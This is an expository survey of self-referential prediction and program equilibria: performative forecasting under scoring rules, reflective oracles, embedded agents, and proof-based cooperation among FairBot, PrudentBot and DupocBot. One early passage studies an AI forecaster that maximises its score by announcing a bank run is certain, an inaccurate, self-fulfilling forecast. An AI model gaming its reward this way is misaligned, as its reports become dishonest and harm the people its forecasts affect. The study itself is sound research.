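We might try to get an agent to report a fixed point by paying it for accuracy. The standard tool is a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which a forecaster maximizes its expected payment by reporting its true beliefs. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who assigns probability p to an event gets 1 − 2(1 − p)² if the event happens and 1 − 2p² if it doesn't. Proper scoring rules assume that the forecast doesn't affect the event.

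Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, drop that assumption. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability of a run is then

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The accurate forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the quadratic rule, their expected scores are 0.82, 0.52 and 0.82. A forecaster who cares only about its score is therefore indifferent between 10% and 90%, although 90% is much worse for the bank. The forecaster gets the highest expected score, 0.892, by announcing that a run is certain. This forecast makes a run very likely, but it is still inaccurate because the probability is then 94.6%, not 100%.

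The reason is fairly general. A proper scoring rule peaks at the accurate forecast, so a small change in the report barely lowers the expected score if the event's probability stays fixed. But the change also alters that probability, which usually makes the event slightly easier or harder to predict. The forecaster gains by moving in the direction that makes it easier. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule, and any fixed point that gives every outcome a positive probability, there is a world in which it is the only fixed point and some other report scores higher. They also show that if the response function f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, a report that gives every outcome a positive probability is almost never both optimal and a fixed point.

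The size of the error depends on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. For yes-or-no questions where this influence is limited, one can design a scoring rule whose optimal reports are arbitrarily close to fixed points, but this is impossible with three or more outcomes. In the simulations with the quadratic rule, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

Another way to get accurate forecasts is to stop rewarding the forecaster for its influence. For example, a designer can repeatedly retrain the forecaster on the outcomes that followed its last forecast, treating those outcomes as fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues show that both this process and prediction markets lead to forecasts at or near fixed points, but not specifically to the best one. In the bank example, retraining moves forecasts away from 60%, so a forecast of 55% falls to 10% and a forecast of 65% rises to 90%.

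### Agents that predict one another

An agent's beliefs can also affect the world through other agents that predict it. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with each other's source code. If each runs the other to predict its move, neither finishes. No other method would let both predict correctly either. If the first shows heads and the second predicts this, the second shows tails. But if the first predicts that, it shows tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it shows heads. Even a halting oracle doesn't help, because it gives answers about ordinary programs but not about programs that consult it.

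*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle that can handle such questions. A query consists of a program M, which may itself consult the oracle, and a threshold p.

- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

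The third rule avoids the paradox. Take a program that queries the oracle on whether its own probability of returning 1 is above ½, then returns the opposite of the answer. If the probability were above ½, the oracle would answer 1 and the program would always return 0. If it were below ½, the program would always return 1. So the probability is exactly ½, and the oracle answers 0 and 1 equally often. FixDT handles the sentence X the same way, by letting b return a set of values at the jump. The proof that reflective oracles exist uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem.

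Suppose actions 1 and 0 have expected utilities u₁ and u₀, on a scale from 0 to 1. To choose between them, an agent can use a program E that returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, which is above ½ exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether E returns 1 with probability above ½, then takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. It never runs its opponent, so it can't loop forever.

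In Matching Pennies, let 1 mean heads, and let r and q be the probabilities that the first and second players, respectively, show heads. The first player's E returns 1 with probability q, and the second player's with probability 1 − r. If q were above ½, the first player would always show heads, so r would be 1. The second player would then always show tails, so q would be 0, a contradiction. A value of q below ½ fails in the same way, so q is ½. A similar argument shows that r is also ½. Each player is indifferent between its two actions, and the random choice comes from the oracle.

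A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their queries correctly. When the answers are correct, each player takes its better action, or may take either if the two are equally good, which is also what a Nash equilibrium requires. Players don't need to be treated as special objects, because an opponent is another part of the program that describes the world.

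Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of the game comes from some reflective oracle, so agents that predict each other consistently make stable decisions, but not necessarily good ones. With the payoffs of Bell and colleagues' coordination game, one oracle leads both players to choose a, for a payoff of 2, and another leads both to choose b, for a payoff of 1. The players' predictions are correct under either oracle, and neither player chose the oracle. The agents also follow causal decision theory, so two copies of the same agent defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

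### Learning who the others are

These players already know the program that describes their world, including their opponents' code. A player who doesn't know its opponents' strategies can start with a prior over the possible strategies and learn by watching. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that in a repeated game such players eventually play something close to a Nash equilibrium, as long as each player's prior gives positive probability to what the others actually do. They called this condition a grain of truth.

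The condition is hard to meet. Suppose each player has a prior over some set of strategies the other might use. The first player's best strategy may lie outside the set that the second considers. If we add it, the second player's beliefs change, so its best strategy may change too, and the new one may lie outside the first player's set. We need a set that already contains the best strategies for players whose priors are over that set.

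Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example, a set of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in the set cooperates until a round chosen in advance, or until someone defects, and then defects forever. Whatever prior a player has over this set, one of the player's best strategies is in the set. Larger sets with this property were hard to find, and several impossibility theorems suggested that there might not be any interesting ones.

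*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses the set of all strategies that programs can compute with one reflective oracle. This set contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for players with any reasonable prior over the set. In a known repeated game, such players eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, players who care mostly about the current round come to show heads about half the time, although the theory does not require them to randomise.

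A similar result holds for players who start out not knowing the game, or even that there are other players. They have to explore more than a pure Bayesian would, and they do this by Thompson sampling. From time to time, each player draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. The probability that each player's strategy is close to a best response tends to 1.

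The strategies can also be limit-computable, meaning an ordinary program can produce a series of approximations that converges to the right answer. This doesn't give a practical algorithm, because nobody can tell how good the current approximation is, but it makes the oracle much closer to being computable than the original existence proof suggested. A 2016 conference paper had found a limit-computable oracle for programs with two possible outputs. Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to more outputs and prove convergence in Kalai and Lehrer's setting, which the earlier paper had not fully done.

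Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved one of the impossibility theorems by adding a tiny random amount to each payoff in a game like Matching Pennies. The two actions are then almost never exactly equal in value, so rational players don't randomise, and they can't both predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their setting doesn't allow arbitrary real numbers as payoffs. The oracle also has some freedom in how it treats programs that never halt, which is enough to make the two values exactly equal. The equilibrium therefore depends on fine details of the oracle, and all the players have to use the same one. Wyeth and colleagues find that assumption hard to justify in general, but suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

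### Agents that predict themselves

A single agent can consult a reflective oracle about itself and its environment without sharing the oracle with other agents. Wyeth and colleagues apply this to Self-AIXI, a variant of Marcus Hutter's idealised agent AIXI. AIXI gives some probability to every computable environment and plans the best course of action. Self-AIXI instead predicts how it will behave later and takes the action that would be best now given that prediction. Each choice improves a little on the behaviour it predicted, and it can learn to predict these improvements too. For this to work, its own strategy must be among those it considers possible. The original proposal assumed this, and reflective oracles provide a set of strategies for which it is true. The proof that Self-AIXI comes to match AIXI still relies on a technical condition that nobody has shown to hold.

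Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its environment, so it can't treat its own choices as evidence about other agents. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents with a single set of beliefs about whole universes, each containing the agent. Such an agent predicts its own actions and observations together. It evaluates an action by conditioning on it, as evidential decision theory recommends, so it can treat the action as evidence about what similar agents will do.

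Suppose one of these agents plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0, 1, 2 and 3. It gives probability s to universes in which the other player is its exact copy, and in the remaining universes the other player cooperates with some fixed probability c. If the agent's action doesn't change s, the expected payoffs are:

- Cooperating: 2s + 2c(1 − s)
- Defecting: s + (2c + 1)(1 − s)

The difference is 2s − 1, so the agent cooperates if it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be its copy, whatever c is. Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents have a principled reason to expect such similarities. If simpler universes get a higher prior probability, universes whose inhabitants share a program get more of it, because describing one inhabitant also describes most of the others' makeup.

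The agents also need a grain of truth, which now means that their prior includes the actual universe, with the agents in it. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles can provide this. They also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, a predictor that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor.

If the agents have a grain of truth, they converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is approximately the best one according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs have to cover actions the agent never takes. To avoid conditioning on events of probability zero, the agent must give every possible history a positive probability, which it can do by considering a universe in which everything happens at random.

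This makes the conditional beliefs well defined but not necessarily sensible. Suppose an agent that cares only about the current round assigns 99% probability to a universe in which it and its copy always defect, and 1% to a completely random one. If it conditions on cooperating, only the random universe remains, where the other player cooperates half the time, so cooperating is worth 1. Defecting is worth about 1.005. The agent therefore defects and so does its copy, just as it expected. Both get 1 in every round, and neither finds out that they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

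## How can two programs cooperate by proving facts about each other?

An agent and its copy can fail to cooperate because each has to guess what the other would do. If they can read each other's source code, they may be able to work it out instead. In a program game, each player submits a program, each program receives the text of the others, and the programs' outputs are the players' moves. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004 for a set of programs where no player can gain by changing only their own program.

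The game here is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The simplest programs ignore the other program's code. CooperateBot always cooperates, and DefectBot always defects. Two DefectBots form a program equilibrium in which each player gets 1, as in the ordinary game. But program games also have better equilibria.

### Matching source text

One program that does better is CliqueBot:

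```
def CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent == source code of CliqueBot:
        return C
    return D
```

It gets its own source code by quining. Two CliqueBots cooperate, so each player gets 2. A player who switches to any other program meets defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. (This works only if the opponent can detect the switch, so undetectable deviations would undermine it.)

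CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares programs' text rather than their behaviour. If one player adds a comment to the code or translates it into another language, the two programs defect against each other, although nothing of substance has changed. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) expect a population of such programs to split into cliques that defect against each other. A designer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to do all the reasoning about them beforehand.

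The obvious alternative is to run the opponent's program, but as in Matching Pennies, two programs that run each other never finish.

### FairBot

FairBot looks for a proof instead:

```
def FairBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(FairBot) = C":
        return C
    return D
```

If PA is sound, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot cooperates only when the opponent's cooperation is provable in PA, and soundness means that everything provable in PA is true.

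Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though mutual defection also seems consistent with their code. To avoid relying on the two programs being identical, let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. PA proves □A → B and □B → A, from the code of the two programs.
2. PA proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B), since a proof of both statements contains a proof of each.
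3. PA therefore proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A and B.

Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, so both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Slepnev. Two FairBots are also a program equilibrium, because neither player gains by switching to a program that defects. The other player's FairBot would then defect too, and the player who switched would get 1 instead of 2.

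The argument depends only on the conditions under which the programs cooperate, so the programs can be written in different languages. They can even search for proofs in formal systems that contradict each other. A FairBot that uses Peano arithmetic (PA) plus "PA is consistent" cooperates with one that uses PA plus "PA is inconsistent", because both systems contain every proof in PA.

### Computing a match level by level

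FairBot is a modal agent. Whether a modal agent cooperates depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent acts against it and against certain simpler modal agents. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because it can treat two programs differently even if they provably always act alike. When any two modal agents play each other, the modal fixed-point theorem guarantees that their formulas determine the outcome.

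We can find that outcome mechanically using the Kripke semantics of provability logic. We compute each program's move at level 0, then level 1, and so on. At each level, a statement counts as provable if it holds at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every statement counts as provable there, even a contradiction. Each program's move eventually stops changing, and that final move is the one the program actually makes, provided PA is sound.

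When FairBot plays against FairBot, each opponent's cooperation counts as provable at level 0, so both cooperate. At level 1, each program checks level 0 and finds that the other cooperated, so both cooperate again. The same happens at every later level. Against DefectBot, FairBot also cooperates at level 0, but DefectBot defects there, so FairBot defects from level 1 on.

This also shows why mutual defection isn't a second solution. FairBot needs a proof to cooperate, and every statement counts as provable at level 0, so it cooperates there. Two programs that needed a proof to defect would instead defect at level 0 and at every later level.

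### What PrudentBot gains

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues warn against thinking of every opponent as a person, which may make exploiting a trusting one seem unkind. Their example is someone with a cold who would rather stay at home than infect others. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, where it might cause an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. On paper, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, yet nobody thinks the patient should cooperate by going out and infecting friends.

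Their PrudentBot cooperates if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. In the level method, a search in PA+1 ignores level 0, because a contradiction counts as provable at that level.

| Program | Opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Later levels |
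| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FairBot | FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot | DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| FairBot | PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot | FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot | DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot | PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot | CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

FairBot defects against DefectBot at every level except 0. The search in PA+1 excludes level 0, so PrudentBot's second condition always holds when it plays FairBot. PrudentBot's first condition is the same as FairBot's, so the match goes like one between two FairBots, with cooperation at every level.

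PrudentBot's first condition always holds against CooperateBot. At level 2, its second condition depends on level 1, where CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so the condition fails and PrudentBot defects. It scores 3 against CooperateBot and still scores 2 against FairBot and copies of itself. It is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot.

PrudentBot needs the stronger system for its second search. If it used plain PA for both searches, the second would include level 0, where FairBot cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot would then defect against FairBot from level 1 on, and it would defect against its own copies for the same reason.

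PrudentBot also needs its check of how the opponent treats DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that any modal agent that provably cooperates with FairBot and considers only how its opponent treats it also cooperates with CooperateBot. Because the agent provably cooperates with FairBot, FairBot provably cooperates with the agent, as CooperateBot does. The agent therefore can't distinguish the two without checking how they treat another program.

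No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because an opponent can punish any feature of another program's code. For example, TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot. Another obstacle is a family of programs that defect at every level up to some number K, just as DefectBot does, and can cooperate only after that. If K is large enough, any modal agent that defects against DefectBot has already settled on defecting against such a program by level K, so the program never cooperates.

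### Searching within a budget

FairBot has to know whether a proof of any length exists, which no real program can always find out. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studied a version that searches only proofs up to a fixed length and then gives up. Its later name is DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

```
def DupocBot(k)(opponent):
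    if a proof of at most k symbols shows
       "opponent(DupocBot(k)) = C":
        return C
    return D
```

DupocBot(k) is unexploitable for every k, again because its formal system proves only truths. But it is unclear whether two copies cooperate. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does, and a proof that traced the first program's search step by step, then the second's search within it, and so on, would never fit into k symbols. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them at first either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports similar results from talks to about 100 graduate students and faculty, about 95% of whom predicted defection after five minutes of discussion.

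In fact the copies cooperate if k is large enough. To show this, Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of proof length. Let □ₖp say that the formal system has a proof of p with at most k symbols, and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. In the simplest case, the theorem has this form:

If the system proves that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k, then there is a threshold k̂ such that the system proves p(k) for every k > k̂.

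The proof follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem, with a limit on the length of each step. It works because a single general proof can cover all large values of k. That proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k mainly requires writing down k, which takes about log k symbols in binary. The system must also confirm, without using too many more symbols, that a short proof exists. The limit of k symbols grows much faster than the total number of symbols needed, so the proof fits within the limit once k is large enough.

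For two copies of DupocBot(k), let p(k) say that they cooperate. The code implies □ₖp(k) → p(k), so they do cooperate for every k above the threshold. The proof doesn't follow the nested searches at all. It uses only the fact that each program cooperates if a short enough proof exists. (Payor's lemma gives a simpler argument for some related programs.)

Critch's result also covers programs that aren't copies and have different budgets. Each must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and must allow longer proofs when the opponent's code is longer. Any two such programs cooperate once both budgets are large enough. Critch and colleagues also describe a randomized program that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. For large k, the probability that two copies both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which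 is 90% when q is 95%.

### The mirror image of DupocBot

CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", has the opposite default:

```
def CupodBot(k)(opponent):
    if a proof of at most k symbols shows
       "opponent(CupodBot(k)) = D":
        return D
    return C
```

CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects, so it never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it. With a budget of 10 symbols, it even cooperates with DefectBot, because 10 symbols are too few to prove that DefectBot defects. Although CupodBot looks friendlier than DupocBot, two CupodBots with large budgets defect against each other, because by bounded Löb they prove that they will. Critch and colleagues conclude that institutions which cooperate only because they don't understand each other well may stop cooperating once they become more transparent to each other. They recommend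 that such institutions first adopt a policy closer to DupocBot's. Barasz and colleagues, by contrast, didn't consider it straightforward to apply their own theorems to governments or companies.

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. Each program is the other with C and D swapped, so one would expect them to make opposite moves, and DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates because it is unexploitable. This argument has a gap, since the formal system might not be symmetric between C and D. If it represents C as 0 and D as 1, for example, a statement about cooperation might have a shorter proof than the corresponding statement about defection.

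*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) closes the gap by specifying the system, for which Critch and colleagues had only listed desired properties. Duclaux and colleagues add to Peano arithmetic two constants, one for each move, and an axiom that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without fixing which is which. They measure a proof's length by its number of symbols, counting every symbol equally. Swapping the two constants throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. The system also has to name programs in such a way that the swap turns the name of DupocBot into the name of CupodBot.

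DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. In this system, swapping the constants turns a proof of either statement into a proof of the other, so both searches succeed or both fail.

- If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But DupocBot would then have proved something false, which is impossible in a sound system.
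- So both fail, and each program makes its default move. DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

This holds for every proof budget k. CupodBot does cooperate and DupocBot does defect, so both programs are searching for a proof of something true, but no such proof is short enough to fit the budget.

### Checking the results by machine

Arguments like these are easy to get wrong, so Duclaux and colleagues formalised theirs in Lean 4, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines and took about two months. Language models wrote most of it, but the kernel rejects invalid proofs however they were written. A reader still has to check that the definitions describe the intended programs and formal system, and Duclaux and colleagues identify ten definitions that the results depend on.

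More than half of the code is for one step in the proof of bounded Löb. If a statement has a proof of length k, the system must be able to prove that such a proof exists without using too many more symbols. Critch and colleagues assumed that the length of this second proof grows in proportion to k. Duclaux and colleagues prove only that it grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. This weaker bound is enough because the argument applies this step only to proofs much shorter than k.

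They also correct Critch and colleagues' claim that a program called DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". This statement is true whenever DIMCID itself defects, so a proof that DIMCID defects can be turned into the proof it is looking for by adding a few symbols. By bounded Löb, DIMCID therefore defects against every opponent, even CooperateBot, if its budget is large enough. In effect it acts on a spurious proof, like the agent that takes the $5 bill. It also follows that DupocBot and DIMCID defect against each other with large budgets, which answers another of Critch and colleagues' open questions.

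### When a program must prove that a search fails

Duclaux and colleagues analysed 78 pairings among twelve programs, nine of which remain unresolved. In these cases, one program has to prove that another program's search finds nothing, and it isn't known whether such a proof fits within the budget.

A program can't always prove within k symbols that a search through proofs of up to k symbols fails. Suppose a program searches these proofs for one showing that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found one, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so in a sound system the search fails and the program defects. No proof of up to k symbols can show that the search fails and hence that the program defects, because the search would have found that proof.

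PrudentBot has to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Against DupocBot, this means proving that DupocBot finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PrudentBot could use the stronger system PA+1 if proof length were unlimited. With a limit, it needs a proof in the original system that no proof of up to about k symbols leads to a contradiction. Such a proof exists for each k because there are only finitely many cases to check. However, Duclaux and colleagues know of no result that settles whether it can be as short as about k symbols.

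They show that a PrudentBot with the same large budget for both searches cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copy if the required proofs fit within that budget, and otherwise defects against both. Barasz and colleagues had expected their theorems to carry over to bounded programs with the right parameters. That may still be true, since PrudentBot could have a larger budget for its second search. But a bounded PrudentBot isn't guaranteed to cooperate just because the unbounded one does.

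### How large does the budget have to be?

Nobody knows how large k must be for two DupocBots to cooperate. Critch's theorem shows that a threshold exists, but neither the theorem nor the Lean formalisation gives its value. Levine lists this as an open problem and asks how much longer the proof of Löb's conclusion can be than the proof of its premise. He notes that a polynomial bound with explicit constants for one standard system would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". As a first experiment, he suggests running bounded searches in a weak formal system and recording the smallest k at which two given programs cooperate.

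Even a modest threshold might be impractical, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs tried the right proof first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that an ordinary computer could run two DupocBots to mutual cooperation using the search methods of existing proof assistants. Such methods would work best for opponents the designer had anticipated, but much of FairBot's appeal was that it could assess unfamiliar ones.

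### Simulation with a random stop

Running the opponent's program becomes feasible if the simulations eventually stop. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program in 2019 that does this by occasionally cooperating without looking:

```
def GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    return opponent(GroundedFairBot)
```

When two of these programs meet, each usually simulates the other, which usually simulates the first, and so on. Eventually one of the simulated programs skips its simulation and cooperates. The program simulating it copies that move, as does every program above it, so both players cooperate. With ε = 0.05, each player's program starts a chain of 19 simulations on average.

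The price is that GroundedFairBot is exploitable, since it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. But if ε is small, this isn't worth exploiting. Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability q. GroundedFairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and the opponent's expected payoff is

1 + 2(ε + (1 − ε)q) − q = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q

If ε is below ½, the opponent's expected payoff is highest when q = 1, where it is 2. With ε = 0.05, an opponent that always defects gets only 1.1. Two GroundedFairBots therefore form a program equilibrium. The opponent can't cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, because its program receives the same input both times.

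A 2025 paper by Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer characterises the equilibria that simulation-based programs can reach. Levine reports that supporters of the simulation approach consider it more robust and easier to understand than the Löbian one. GroundedFairBot's running time is also easy to estimate from ε and the time one run takes, while even the budget DupocBot needs is unknown. But GroundedFairBot needs a source of randomness that its opponent can't predict. Otherwise, the opponent could defect whenever GroundedFairBot was going to cooperate without first running a simulation.

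## Is there a simpler route to provable cooperation than Löb's theorem?

The proof that two FairBots cooperate relies on Löb's theorem, whose own proof needs an extra sentence ψ that has nothing to do with either program. In 2023 Critch published a shorter argument for a slightly different kind of program, in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. It uses a lemma by James Payor:

If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

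Löb's theorem has the simpler premise □x → x. In Payor's lemma, x has to follow from the provability of that premise.

### Six steps

Given the assumption, PA proves each of the following.

1. x → (□x → x), because a true statement follows from anything.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by necessitation.
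6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

The proof of Payor's lemma uses only propositional logic, necessitation and distribution. The proof of Löb's theorem also needs the iteration rule, □p → □□p, and the diagonal lemma to construct ψ. Kumar (2023) points out in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* that Payor's lemma therefore holds even in K, the weakest normal modal logic. The box can stand for anything that obeys necessitation and distribution, not just provability.

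The level-by-level method for computing matches between programs shows how Löb's theorem and Payor's lemma differ. Suppose x fails at some level. Under Löb's premise, □x must fail there too, so x fails at some lower level, then at a still lower one, and so on, which is impossible only because the levels eventually run out. Under Payor's premise, □(□x → x) fails, so there is a lower level where □x holds but x fails. The same reasoning then gives an even lower level where x fails. But □x means that x holds at every lower level, so we reach a contradiction after two steps, however many levels there are.

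### Three agents

Critch applies the lemma to a Prisoner's Dilemma with three players. Let A, B and C say that the first, second and third agents cooperate, and let E say that all three do. Each agent has its own proof system, which includes PA, and □₁, □₂ and □₃ express provability in these systems. Without a subscript, □p now means that all three systems prove p. The agents' code makes the following provable in PA:

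- □₁(□E → E) → A
- □₂(□E → E) → B
- □₃(□E → E) → C

If all three systems prove □E → E, all three agents cooperate. PA therefore proves □(□E → E) → E. The combined box obeys necessitation and distribution because each of the three boxes does. Payor's lemma then applies with E as x, so PA proves E and everyone cooperates.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, also by Critch, states the condition in ordinary language. A group is trustworthy, in a narrow sense, if it will cooperate once it has verified that it will. This can fail if the verifier has bugs or people misunderstand their own group. Each agent cooperates if it can verify that the group is trustworthy in this sense.

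Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for this route, against about 18 for a proof that starts by proving Löb's theorem. The counts fairly measure what a reader has to follow, but Löb's theorem only needs to be proved once, and the FairBot argument then takes four lines. They also don't measure how long a program would have to search for a proof.

If Critch's agents all use the same system, they behave like a group version of FairBot, though the proof that they cooperate is easier. By Löb's theorem, □(□E → E) is equivalent to □E, so an agent that cooperates exactly when it can prove □E → E acts just like one that cooperates exactly when it can prove E.

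Suppose the third player in Critch's post is a DefectBot, so that E is provably false. Then □E → E is true as long as E isn't provable, and an agent that could prove □E → E would cooperate with a defector. If all the systems are PA, to prove it the agent would have to prove that PA is consistent, which Löb's theorem rules out. So although the proof that these agents cooperate with each other doesn't use Löb's theorem, the guarantee that nobody can exploit them still depends on it.

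The guarantee can also fail if the agents' proof systems differ in strength. An agent that uses PA+1 can prove that PA is consistent, and therefore that a partner using PA will never prove E. The PA+1 agent can then prove □E → E and will cooperate with the DefectBot.

### Payor's own constructions

Payor described five related designs in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023). In the first, A cooperates exactly when it can prove A → B, and B cooperates if it can prove A. Since A cooperates only if it finds a proof, the iteration rule gives A → □A. B's code gives □A → B. Together these prove A → B, so A cooperates, and B can prove this and cooperates too.

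Payor thinks the design is flawed because it works only if B can rule out A cooperating for any reason other than a proof. He therefore changes A's condition to □A → B, meaning "if my cooperation is provable, you cooperate". B's code now supplies the required proof directly. If A cooperates only on this condition, it also cannot be exploited, because its cooperation implies □A and then □□A. Together, □□A and □(□A → B) give □B, so B cooperates if the system is sound.

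With three agents, each can check that the other two would cooperate if its own cooperation were provable. This works, but the proof is harder to follow because it must first show that two of them cooperate if the third provably does. The agents can instead rely on a shared process X. Each agent cooperates if it can prove that X activates, and X activates exactly when X can prove □X → (A and B and C). That proof follows directly from the agents' code. Payor doesn't clearly prefer this version, since a group that relies on one process can be manipulated if the process does its checks badly.

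By the end of the post, he suspects that his designs are closer to Löb's theorem than he had hoped, and he uses one of them to prove the theorem. Suppose PA proves □p → p, and let X be a sentence with X ↔ □(X → p).

1. X → □X, by iteration, since X is equivalent to a statement that something is provable.
2. X → (□X → □p), by distribution.
3. X → p, from lines 1 and 2 and the assumption □p → p.
4. X, because line 3 is provable.
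5. p, from lines 3 and 4.

In a later note, Payor says he thinks these constructions have a better foundation than the Löbian ones, but he can't yet explain why.

### What an agent has to endorse

In *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025), Demski calls x "reality" and □x "belief". He calls the implication □x → x "reliability", since belief is then a good guide to reality, and he calls □(□x → x), the belief in that reliability, "trust". By Löb's theorem, trust implies belief. People usually take this as bad news, because an agent can trust its belief in x only if it already believes x.

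A designer can use either result by choosing a desirable x and writing the agents' code so that the result's premise is provable.

| | Löb | Payor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Premise** | □x → x | □(□x → x) → x |
| **What the designer arranges** | Belief in x brings x about | Trust in that belief brings x about |
| **What each agent checks before cooperating** | Whether everyone provably cooperates | Whether provable cooperation by everyone would lead everyone to cooperate |

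A commenter objects to calling □x → x "reliability", since an agent for which it holds may be making x true because it believes x. The commenter calls the implication "hope for x" instead. The agent is endorsing x if x is good, but going along with something it could have prevented if x is bad. The commenter suggests reading □x as "x is probable". People who respond to a probable disaster by helping to cause it make it more probable, like depositors who withdraw their money because they expect a bank run. For a terrible x, an agent could adopt the opposite rule, □x → ¬x. A consistent system then can't prove x, although x may still happen for another reason.

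The commenter compares Payor's condition to an assurance contract, in which people promise to pay for a project if enough others promise too. Signing such a contract is easier than donating unconditionally, and if everyone signs, the project gets funded. Each signer still has to decide whether the project is worth funding.

Neither theorem helps with that decision. Let D be the statement that all three agents defect, and suppose that each agent defects if it can prove □D → D. With D in place of E, the same six steps prove that everyone defects. A single agent can't follow both this rule and Critch's, because PA would then prove that the agent both cooperates and defects. Its designer has to give one rule priority, and that choice determines the result, much as Slepnev's program returned whichever number it tried first.

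Critch's rule applies only to a game in which someone has already defined "cooperation". An agent that could find a good x for itself would be more useful, so Demski tried to use Payor's lemma to construct a procedure for finding one, modelled on proof-based updateless decision theory. He wasn't sure he had found the right analogy, and he doubted that his procedure generalised Critch's rule.

### Why Löb's theorem fails for probable beliefs

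Payor's lemma interests Demski mainly because it may still work for uncertain agents. Cooperation based on Löb's theorem can depend on whether an agent reasons in PA or PA+1. An agent that is confident in both systems shouldn't have to care which it uses.

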